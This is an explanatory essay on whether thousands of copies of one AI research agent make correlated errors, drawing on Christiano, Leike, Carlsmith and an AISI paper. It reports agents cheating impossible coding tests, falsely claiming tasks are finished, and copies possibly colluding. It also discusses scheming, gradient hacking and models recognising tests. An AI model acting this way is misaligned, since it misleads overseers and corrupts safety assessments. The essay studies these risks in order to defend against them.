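# Correlated errors among many copies of an AI alignment researcher: when small mistakes add up to a large risk

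## Low-stakes decisions and research done by many copies

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI systems now do part of this research, and most of the decisions they make in it are small. Suppose that a research agent, a language model that can run code and work through a task in many steps, has trained twenty small models to test whether a new training method makes them more honest. Three of the training runs failed when the loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce, rose sharply halfway through. The agent leaves those three out of the plot. If that choice is wrong, it does little harm, because the plot makes the method look only slightly better than it is and somebody who repeats the experiment will probably find the mistake.

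Suppose 10,000 copies of the same model face that choice, each in its own experiment. A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, but they may have different prompts, tasks and memories. If training has taught all of them the same rule of thumb, that a run with a spike in the loss is a technical fault and can be dropped, then all 10,000 plots will be biased in the same direction. The plots will agree with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the bias.

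One argument for letting AI systems do alignment research is that nearly all the decisions involved are low-stakes, since a mistake does little harm and people can correct it. Critics answer that this reasoning fails when thousands of copies make the decisions, because the copies may make the same mistakes or act together.

### How much research copies already do

Much of the work in alignment research is ordinary research work, such as writing code, launching training runs, reading logs, drawing plots and deciding what to try next. An agent that can do these things for one branch of AI research can do them for another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explicitly concludes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

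Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a count of such agents. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly measuring how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Together they made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 1,000 a day for each of the 30,000. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of them to a human.

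Only some of those 30,000 agents were doing alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that the company considers these shares conservative, because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. If the agents were divided in the same proportion as the computing power, which is a guess, about 3,600 of them were on safety work at a given moment, and they may not all have run the same version of Claude. The round figure of 10,000 copies of one model doing alignment research is therefore probably a little above what one company runs today.

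The agents also work under more supervision than the word "researcher" suggests. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It estimated that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that people remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of the models as research assistants. However, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), published by The Indian Express, also quotes METR as reporting "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic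 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and a growing share of researchers ran four or more agent sessions at once, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks agents finished alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. OpenAI wrote in September that people still judge which results to pursue. This is a safeguard, but people increasingly base those judgements on plots that agents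 have drawn.

Human attention is already scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes human code review as the new constraint inside Anthropic now that Claude generates more of the code.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made precise the idea that small decisions call for less caution while he was looking for a part of the alignment problem that he could work on separately. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions in it. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than developers need to collect fresh data and retrain.

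This removes one of the long-standing worries about machine learning, that a model that does well in the situations it was trained on may do badly in new ones. Researchers call this problem distributional shift. Developers cannot foresee every new situation, but in a low-stakes setting they do not have to. When the model does badly, they train it on what happened, and it adapts. The bad decisions it makes before then do little harm in total, because they are a small share of all its decisions and each does little harm.

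Retraining cannot supply the right objective. A human or automated grader has to score a wrongly omitted run as a mistake. If the grader makes the same mistake as the agent, retraining every hour will not help. For Christiano, the merit of his definition is that it sets other problems aside and leaves the choice of a good objective as the main difficulty.

His formal version describes a system that makes T decisions, one after another. Each possible choice has a value, namely how well things can be expected to turn out if the system makes that choice now and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let d be the largest difference that one choice can make to this value (Christiano writes ρ). Let k be the retraining lag, the number of decisions that the system makes before its developers can notice an error and train it away. The goal is then to fall short of an aligned model,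 over all T decisions together, by no more than the order of

d · k · √T

"Of the order" leaves out a constant factor, so the expression gives the shortfall's rate of growth but not its size. Because the permitted shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, it only doubles over four times as many decisions, and the shortfall per decision halves. Given enough time, the shortfall per decision becomes negligible compared with the value of the work. But the guarantee is meaningful only if d · k, the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake.

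Christiano argues for the bound by first showing that the total shortfall equals the sum, over all decisions, of the gap in value between the aligned model's choice and the actual one. This holds because each choice is valued on the assumption that later behaviour is aligned, so the value left after one actual choice is the value from which the next aligned choice would start. He then uses online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act. Models are typically trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts their weights after each batch of examples. If the training signal measures the gaps correctly on average, this procedure will keep their sum within the stated order.

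Mathematicians have proved this last step only for convex losses, roughly those whose graph is a single bowl. Christiano acknowledges that a neural network's loss is not convex, but offers a heuristic reason to expect a similar result: whatever stops training from finding the best model should handicap aligned and misaligned models alike. That may well be right, and he said that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it. But the argument covers only models that training can find. The human researchers whose work the agents take over might do better than any of those models, and the bound doesn't compare the agents with them.

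Christiano makes a second concession that matters more for research. Nobody can compute the true value of each choice, since some of it depends on facts that emerge only years later. He therefore settles for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, on what people can judge at the time. Alignment research involves many such choices. For example, researchers may learn whether the three missing runs pointed to a real defect in the training method only when someone applies the method to a much larger model.

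### From one copy to 10,000

Christiano's formula describes a single stream of decisions and has no term for the number of copies. The extension below, which is not his, treats the decisions of all copies as one stream. This seems reasonable because the copies share weights and one round of retraining corrects them all.

If each copy makes 100 research decisions a day, the lag depends on the number of copies and how often the developers retrain.

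| Copies | Decisions a day | k with weekly retraining | k with retraining every 90 days | Largest loss from one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 700 | 9,000 | d |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 7 million | 90 million | d |

The last column shows a problem with deciding whether to delegate work by asking how much harm one wrong decision could do. This per-decision stakes assessment gives the same answer for one copy as for 10,000, even though the product d · k is 10,000 times larger for the fleet. Suppose each wrong exclusion wastes one hour of a researcher's time. A single copy that gets every choice wrong for a week wastes 700 hours, about four months of one person's work. The fleet wastes 7 million hours, or about 3,500 working years. To bring k down to 700, its developers would have to retrain the fleet about once a minute.

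The table's assumptions are not extreme. Anthropic's agents made more than ten times as many decisions a day as the table uses, although most were presumably routine steps rather than judgements about evidence. The table also assumes weekly retraining, which is frequent.

A weaker guarantee does not mean that harm is likely, however. Damage reaches d · k only if every decision in the week is as bad as it can be, and an agent that chooses well 99 times in 100 does far less damage than that. The formula also exaggerates the disadvantage of a large fleet. Over the same year, a fleet makes 10,000 times as many decisions as one copy, so √T grows a hundredfold and the whole expression a millionfold, while the amount of research grows only 10,000-fold.

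For convex losses, we can do better than that by assigning the decisions in rotation to k separate learners, so that each gets feedback on one decision before making its next. Each learner then handles T/k decisions with a shortfall on the order of d · √(T/k), for a combined shortfall on the order of d · √(k · T). With this bound, the shortfall per decision is no greater for the fleet than for a single copy over the same period. The total shortfall still grows, but only in proportion to the amount of research done.

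So the fleet's size alone does not make the average decision worse, at least where the theory applies. But no such device changes the wait for the first correction. The fleet makes 7 million decisions before it arrives, and if those can add up to something irreversible, good average behaviour in later years will not fix it.

### Small decisions and the aggregate

From the start, Christiano defined low stakes in terms of all the AI systems in the world together, which must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from people. If they try, developers must have time to collect data and change the systems' behaviour before anything irreversible happens. A setting fails this requirement if 10,000 copies could together do irreversible harm within a week, even if no copy could do so alone and each decision matters little. In an exchange with readers, Christiano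 added that the assumption is about the problem developers face in the world, and can't be used to justify a method that introduces high stakes of its own. Running 10,000 copies at once, when ten could have made the same decisions more slowly, looks like such a method.

The calculation behind the bound leads to the same conclusion and shows how assessing the stakes of each decision separately can go wrong. Suppose a company will adopt the new training method if most of 10,000 plots favour it, and that honest plots would not. The first 5,000 flattering plots do no harm by Christiano's measure, since honest ones could still prevent a majority. The next one guarantees a majority, so his measure assigns it nearly all the harm of adopting a bad method, which means d was never small. But the agent that drew that plot had three failed runs in front of it, like all the others, so someone who reads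 the logs one at a time can't identify it and will put d far too low.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He grants that AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, with the situation deteriorating in "a thousand tiny pieces". Continual retraining does not help if the people scoring the changes cannot recognise which ones are bad.

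Few people would dispute that one exclusion from one plot is a small matter. The disputed step is inferring that the setting is low-stakes because each decision is small, and that depends on how the mistakes of different copies are related. Errors are random if each copy goes wrong for its own reasons, so that one agent drops runs that would have counted against the method while another drops runs that would have supported it. Errors are shared if many copies make the same mistake for the same reason, whether or not they communicate, as when all of them treat a spike in the loss as a technical fault. Errors are coordinated if copies adjust their choices to one another to reach a common result, such as by leaving out whatever would make their successor look unsafe. Coordination that works against the people who oversee the copies is usually called collusion. How much each kind of error raises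 the chance of a joint failure has to be calculated, but a single agent's log can look the same in every case, with three failed runs and a plausible reason for leaving them out.

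## The case that small research decisions can be delegated

Developers could delegate alignment research without showing that the agents' mistakes are unrelated, as long as people could find the mistakes that matter and correct them in time. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, makes the fullest case that people can do this, together with his replies to readers beneath it. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever were already leading a team at OpenAI that aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike discussed that plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

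### A researcher whose work people can read

Leike argues that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, might be extremely hard to align because people could no longer follow what it does. He proposes the easier target of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do that research. People would then never have to align a superintelligence directly. If they could eventually have worked out how to align one, a model of equal ability can too.

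In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for the lower target, which he calls an alignment MVP, borrowing Leike's phrase "minimum viable product". An aligned superintelligence would do alignment research at least as well as people do, so it would count as an MVP. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier.

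Alignment researchers can also understand human-level work, since it falls within their expertise. They can read the agent's code, look at its plots and ask whether the conclusion follows.

Leike expects the automated researcher to arrive gradually. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic, running standard jobs such as evaluations mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. Every model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Leike thinks that the remaining steps are small improvements to existing models and that developers can adjust their safeguards at each step. If he is right, many shared errors should appear while people still do enough of the work to notice them.

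Leike's evidence that adjustment works comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better in these audits than Claude Opus 4 had in May. After Leike's colleagues added training data aimed at agentic misalignment (harmful conduct, such as blackmail, by a model acting as an agent), such conduct fell to almost zero in their tests. So people can often train away a fault they have identified and can measure, but these results are weaker evidence about faults nobody has looked for. The auditor and the judge are also language models, and Leike calls the method very imperfect, though the best available.

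Others draw different conclusions from the same trend. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models have become better aligned, but says the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with their capabilities.

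### Finding the decisions that matter

In a comment on Leike's essay, the researcher Jacob Pfau objected that copies of one model would make correlated errors of judgement throughout their work, with nobody independent to catch them. Leike agreed that this is a worry, but he expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When people find an error that the copies share, they can "prompt around" it by changing the copies' instructions.

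Once somebody notices that agents are leaving out training runs with a spike in the loss, one line added to the prompt can tell all 10,000 copies to report every run, and the copies can redraw their old plots from the logs. Ten thousand human researchers with the same bad habit would take years to give it up. So although shared weights spread an error to every copy, they also make it easy to correct. A new prompt takes effect faster than retraining, so the retraining lag k falls to little more than the number of decisions made before anyone notices the error. At a million decisions a day, an error that people notice on the third day still affects three million decisions, but agents can redo most of them.

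Reviewing a random sample also helps, although Leike doesn't make this point. If a fifth of all plots contain the same mistake, a random sample of 20 will include at least one about 99% of the time. If only one plot in 1,000 contains it, a reviewer would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Errors that nearly every copy makes are therefore the easiest to come across, but the reviewer still has to recognise them.

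Pfau also pointed out that an agent makes dozens of judgement calls in writing a single codebase, such as how to structure it and what to plot, and that people can't realistically check them all. Leike replied that most of them "arguably don't matter that much". This seems right for a lot of research work. A badly organised program or an unnecessary plot wastes time but doesn't change what the researchers conclude.

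Suppose only one decision in 100 could change a conclusion. A fleet making a million decisions a day would make 10,000 that could. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 830 hours, or a day's work for roughly 100 people. A large company could afford that if it knew which 10,000 decisions to check. Checking finished results instead of single decisions would take less time.

Agents may also lack research taste, the sense for which questions and findings are worth pursuing. Leike suggests training them on examples of good taste. Failing that, developers can let agents try many ideas, filter the findings, and have agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. A small calculation shows how computing time could substitute for taste. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas are good and always pass their tests, while each of the other 990 has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The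 first round then yields 10 good ideas and about 50 bad ones. If each survivor has to pass two more independent tests, the expected number of bad ideas left is about 0.12. The calculation assumes that bad ideas pass by luck, and not because every test has the same flaw.

Even if none of this works, Leike expects a large gain, because decisions based on taste take up only a small part of his colleagues' research time. People could keep making those decisions and leave the engineering to agents. He also thinks agents only need good judgment on tasks that people can judge well, and developers can collect examples from alignment researchers doing those tasks.

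### Tasks with a score

Some research doesn't need a reviewer's judgement to settle whether it succeeded. Leike lists several areas where his field can measure progress. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, as people may one day have to teach models more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success there by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

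PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong student's score after learning from that teacher, and c is the student's score after learning from correct answers instead. If w is 60%, s is 75% and c is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

If one copy invents a teaching method, another reviews it, and both overlook the same flaw, their agreement doesn't raise the PGR, because the score comes from correct answers that neither of them wrote. The benchmark provides a grader that doesn't share the agents' mistake, which retraining alone could not do. Anthropic calls a task with such a grader "outcome-gradable". In its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers.

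Leike proposes automated audits as the measure for production models, and automated attacks on the safeguards as the measure for AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are misaligned. In other areas, people could write a scoring rubric, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. These measures are less independent than a set of correct answers. If copies of the same model act as auditors or apply the rubric, they may reward the same mistakes they make as researchers.

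Even a sound benmark tests only what it measures. If it scores just the best model that a training method produces, a method that crashes in three runs out of 20 can still get a perfect score. One reader of Leike's essay doubted that PGR measures the hard part of the problem. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' gains vanished in production. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His team gave agents a measurable problem partly because they hoped that solving it would help people supervise work that has no such measure.

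### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if they can evaluate the work, deal with scheming, and put in enough time and resources. He thinks they could plausibly fail at any of these.

Evaluation can fail even when a model has no hidden plan. The model may appeal to the evaluator's biases (sycophancy) or cheat on the test (reward hacking). It may also produce work that people don't know how to judge. Scientists already judge human-level research when they review colleagues' papers, but they usually also have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. Researchers can gather some evidence by training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that they can still grade. If it does well on those, they have some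 reason to trust it on problems they can't grade.

How much they need this depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most hopeful about experimental work. He compares it to physics and biology, where people have a good record of settling disagreements, and adds that alignment researchers can repeat experiments at computer speed and look inside the models they study. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes overall strategies and safety cases (arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use). People have to judge this work before any experiment or proof can help, so they can only think and argue, as philosophers do, and their disagreements tend to last.

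Carlsmith therefore proposes starting with experimental research and using it to get better at evaluating everything else. Agents could, for example, plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested.

Small decisions can become hard to check when a safety claim depends on many of them together. Whether to exclude three runs is an experimental question that another experiment can answer, but it is partly a conceptual question whether thousands of such experiments together show that the next model is safe. Carlsmith accepts this for the safety case of an MVP.

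In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that experimental science also depends on insights that experiments don't supply. The reader had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment hadn't measured what the experimenters thought it had. Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests this explanation, people can probably test it. The reader replied that people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. This is a problem for anyone relying on copies as reviewers, because copies with a blind spot, a kind of error that a model makes and also fails to notice when checking work, will report that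 nothing is missing.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that developers face many of the same problems when they automate other research, and have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But he points out that developers can try again if a mistake in capabilities research ruins a training run, whereas they may not get another chance after a mistake in a safety case.

Scheming makes all of this harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and says the delegation plan includes checking that agents aren't scheming. Reviewers who catch accidental bugs may miss deliberately hidden ones, and scheming agents could also withhold good work. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first models able to do top-level alignment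 research wouldn't be either. If they were, developers would have to detect and prevent the scheming, or accept only research they could check rigorously enough to rule out sabotage. He finds the last option scary and wants it to be temporary at most.

### What delegation depends on

Leike acknowledges the weakest part of his case. For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on overseeing capable models focused on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and it made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks his colleagues had reliable answers for don't benefit from extended reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. He describes automated alignment research as another hard task without clear criteria for success. He also says it isn't clear how to go far beyond human level, and he leaves that for the automated researcher to figure out. By then, people may no longer be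 able to read its work as they would a colleague's.

Even when AI researchers are at human level, people must be able to tell which results are important. That is fairly easy when a result is surprising or a release depends on it. It is much harder when copies overlook a warning sign, because the experiment seems to have turned up nothing and nobody has a reason to look closer. Automated systems may also do the first sorting, as they already do with agents' transcripts at Anthropic. If those systems miss the same warning signs as the copies, people may never see the results that most need their attention.

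For delegation to work, shared errors must also be visible in the results that people do read. To discover that 10,000 agreeing plots all omit the failed runs, a reader has to go back to the logs, repeat some of those runs, or test the method in a way that doesn't depend on the agents' choices.

Finally, the errors must become apparent before anyone makes an irreversible decision. Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research proceed and step in only when they identify a problem, but adds in a footnote that they have to do so before it is "too late". A company that discovers the omitted runs while testing its next model can drop the training method and start again, but it can't take back the model's weights if it has already published them.

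## The case that shared honest errors make the whole high-stakes

Much of the evidence a company uses to decide whether a new model is safe enough to deploy comes from alignment research. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that automating this research could lead a company to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one and deploy it. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, assumes that none of the research agents is scheming, though they may still make mistakes or occasionally cheat on a test.

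### Many findings, one decision

The four researchers examine a plan that works in generations. Copies of the current model and human researchers study how to align the next model, then combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its own successor. The assessment therefore also has to show that people will be able to judge the new model's research, because otherwise they will have no sound basis for assessing the model after it.

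An overall safety assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. Early on, people put it together themselves, sometimes from something as informal as a survey of research staff. Later, agents do more of this work, and people act more like a funding body reading the results of research it has funded.

Bowkis and co-authors are concerned that such a plan could fail without anyone noticing. The research would look convincing and the assessment would show a low risk, but the next model would be misaligned. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the second case, the company at least knows that it has failed and can stop.

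As with the 10,000 plots, a per-decision stakes assessment would rate each finding as low-stakes, but the release decision depends on all of them together. That decision can be wrong because many of the findings are wrong, which the paper calls an output-level failure, or because people or agents combine correct findings incorrectly, which it calls an aggregation-level failure.

### Errors inside single findings

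An overall safety assessment is meant to establish whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it could, but researchers can't measure this directly without giving the model the opportunity. Instead they measure how honestly it answers test questions, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or test a technique on a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much these results show about the model's behaviour in use. Capabilities research has less of this problem, because a benchmark usually shows whether a change has helped.

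Judging what such results mean is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people agree on which photographs show one, so they can train a model to recognise buses. But if people's judgements are wrong in a consistent direction, training a model on them will make it wrong in the same direction.

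Scientists have often made mistakes of this kind. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave this up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses the example to show that expert judgement can fail badly and that repeated testing eventually corrects it. This correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment it may come too late, since a company could discover that an assessment was over-optimistic from the behaviour of a model it has already deployed.

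Some evidence suggests that agents produce false results when a task is too hard for them. The paper cites developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, though, and the developers caught these errors. The figures are therefore evidence that agents make errors under pressure, but not that people will miss them. Bowkis and his co-authors acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

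An error spreads further when it is in a measure that other research uses. So far people have invented most of the measures, including performance gap recovered, and agents have tried to improve their scores on them. Once agents start inventing measures, a flaw in one will affect every study that optimises for it, even if the agents do everything else correctly.

### Why reviewers may miss the errors

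Human research contains plenty of errors too, but Bowkis and his co-authors give five reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to find.

One of them is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might remove 72 of those 80, but it gives the agent no reason to stop making the 20 that nobody noticed. The agent's research has improved, because it now makes only 28 errors, but reviewers catch just 8 of them, or 29%, compared with 80% before. Human researchers also want their colleagues' approval, but according to the paper, training pushes AI research towards approval more strongly.

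Training could also create new errors of the kind that reviewers miss. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example from the board game Go. A program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength picks up bad habits that happen to beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Human reviewers' ability is also roughly fixed, so an agent could learn to satisfy them without doing good research.

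Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer probably wouldn't look for it, although anyone who noticed could fix it in seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test even without a careless file name. If thousands of copies have the same habit, all their tests may give reassuring results, because a scheming model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

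Copies are more likely than human colleagues to share such habits because they have the same weights, training data and reward model, an automated grader that scores outputs during training. If that grader is biased, its bias will probably affect every copy. Researchers would need to measure how much more alike this shared training makes the copies' errors.

The amount of research also makes checking harder. Agents that write more papers make more errors in total, and reviewers who have to rush will miss more of those errors. Reviewers will also find it harder to see how the papers depend on each other, because the number of pairs to compare grows from 45 for ten papers to almost half a million for 1,000.

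Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has picked up from more data than anyone could read. Even arguments about much simpler material can be too hard to check. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. One winning strategy was to present a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could only insist that there must be a mistake, and the other could reply that an opponent who knew of one would point it out. Irving says that there is still no good solution. Unlike the dishonest debaters, the paper's agents aren't trying to win with a false answer, but if training rewards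 them for convincing people, they could come to produce such arguments without intending to deceive.

### Pfau's objection to Leike

Pfau had already made part of this case in his comment on Leike's essay, where he worried about correlated errors. In his view, individual scientists often judge badly, but people can still trust science because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field in which one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research would lose that protection.

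The paper also discusses his point that agents make judgement calls in all of their work. Bowkis and his co-authors point out that this is true even of automated red teaming, a seemingly well-defined task in which agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The agents have to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Leike's reply that most such calls don't matter much is a good answer if the errors are unrelated, since many of them will then cancel out, but it is less convincing if thousands of unimportant calls all favour the same conclusion.

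Pfau also claimed that supervision will become less reliable. Developers now have many human examples of how rigorous work relates to looser judgement. Mathematicians, for instance, write proofs and also explain them in ordinary language, so a model can learn what a faithful explanation looks like. As models move beyond what people have done, developers will have fewer such examples, and training will depend more on which outputs people say they prefer, a guide Pfau considers much weaker.

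When Leike answered that developers can collect more examples from alignment researchers, Pfau replied that he was more concerned that agents would become good at research in ways people can't understand. Experienced scientists often can't explain their research taste, and an agent that gets through many papers' worth of work in a week could quickly develop its own. People would then have to either follow the agent's taste or overrule it and lose much of the speed that automation was supposed to bring. Even if the agent's taste were excellent, people would have trouble distinguishing it from subtly bad taste.

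### Ten reassuring findings

Even if reviewers catch every error in the individual findings, the overall safety assessment can still be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same assumption. That assumption might be the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one character from the many a language model has learned to imitate. If the theory is correct, good behaviour in tests is evidence about that character, and therefore about how the model will behave elsewhere, but if it is false, the evidence may be much weaker.

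The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones below are illustrative. Suppose that before reading any of the papers, a reviewer thinks the next model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each finding is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is.

If the findings are independent, the reviewer can multiply these ratios. Ten findings then favour safety by 59,049 to 1 (3¹⁰), and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.0017%.

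Now suppose that all ten findings depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the ten reassuring findings just as readily as a safe one. There are then two ways in which a scheming model could have produced them. The assumption may be true, in which case ten reassuring findings in a row would be an extraordinary coincidence, or it may be false, in which case they are no surprise at all. Compared with a safe model, the likelihood that a scheming model produces all ten is

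0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100015

The evidence therefore favours safety by slightly less than 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. More findings would shrink the first term but can't change the 0.1.

| Reassuring findings | Probability of scheming if the findings are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
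| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

If a reviewer with only one paper overlooks the assumption, the error is small: the reviewer arrives at 25% when the correct answer is 29%. With ten papers, the same oversight leads the reviewer to underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. Checking each paper carefully on its own therefore doesn't protect the overall assessment.

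Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall from about 9% to about 1%. They could do nearly as well by basing five of the ten papers on a different assumption that also has a 10% chance of being false, as long as the two assumptions don't tend to fail together.

The example makes the strong assumption that the findings would look just as good if the theory behind them were false. In practice, a false theory often leads to results that don't fit together or an experiment that comes out unexpectedly. Suppose a false theory made each reassuring finding only 80% as likely, whether or not the model was scheming. Ten such findings in a row would then be evidence for the theory, and the probability of scheming would be about 1.2%. So the limit on what further findings can add is strict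 only for errors that leave no trace in the results.

### Dependencies that nobody has noticed

The calculation was possible only because someone had identified the assumption and estimated how likely it was to be false. Some dependencies are easy to identify, such as two papers using the same dataset or the same technique for examining a model's internal activity. Researchers can then give the two papers less combined weight, repeat one with different data, and withdraw both if the dataset turns out to be faulty. One reader of the paper had been building an interface that shows shared datasets and assumptions next to the results that depend on them, but hadn't yet found a version worth using.

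Researchers in effect treat an assumption as certain when none of them has noticed it. They could allow for this by setting aside some probability for unknown flaws. If they think there is a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all their findings and leaves no trace, they should never count those findings as more than 20 to 1 evidence in favour of safety. But they can't learn from the findings whether the right figure is 5% or 30%.

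Comparing papers two at a time won't reveal every dependency either. Suppose somebody tosses two coins and records how each lands and whether they match. Any one of these three facts gives no information about either of the others, but any two determine the third. Bowkis and his co-authors note that groups of research papers can be related in a similar way even when no two papers are.

Dependencies can also change suddenly when a new model arrives. The paper's example is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it, for instance to protect a goal that its developers want to remove. Many papers may reasonably assume that current models can't do this. If the next model can, all those papers fail at once, although they had never failed together before. In the ten-paper example, suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false for the current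 model but a 60% chance for its more capable successor. The same ten papers would then leave a 38% probability of scheming.

Another reader compared this to the way analysts priced bundles of mortgages and other loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The analysts had estimated how often borrowers would default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. The individual models looked reasonable, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell. The reader doubted that a better method of combining the evidence would have prevented the disaster, because nobody involved had a reason to question the framework that determined what counted as evidence.

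### Proposals for combining correlated evidence

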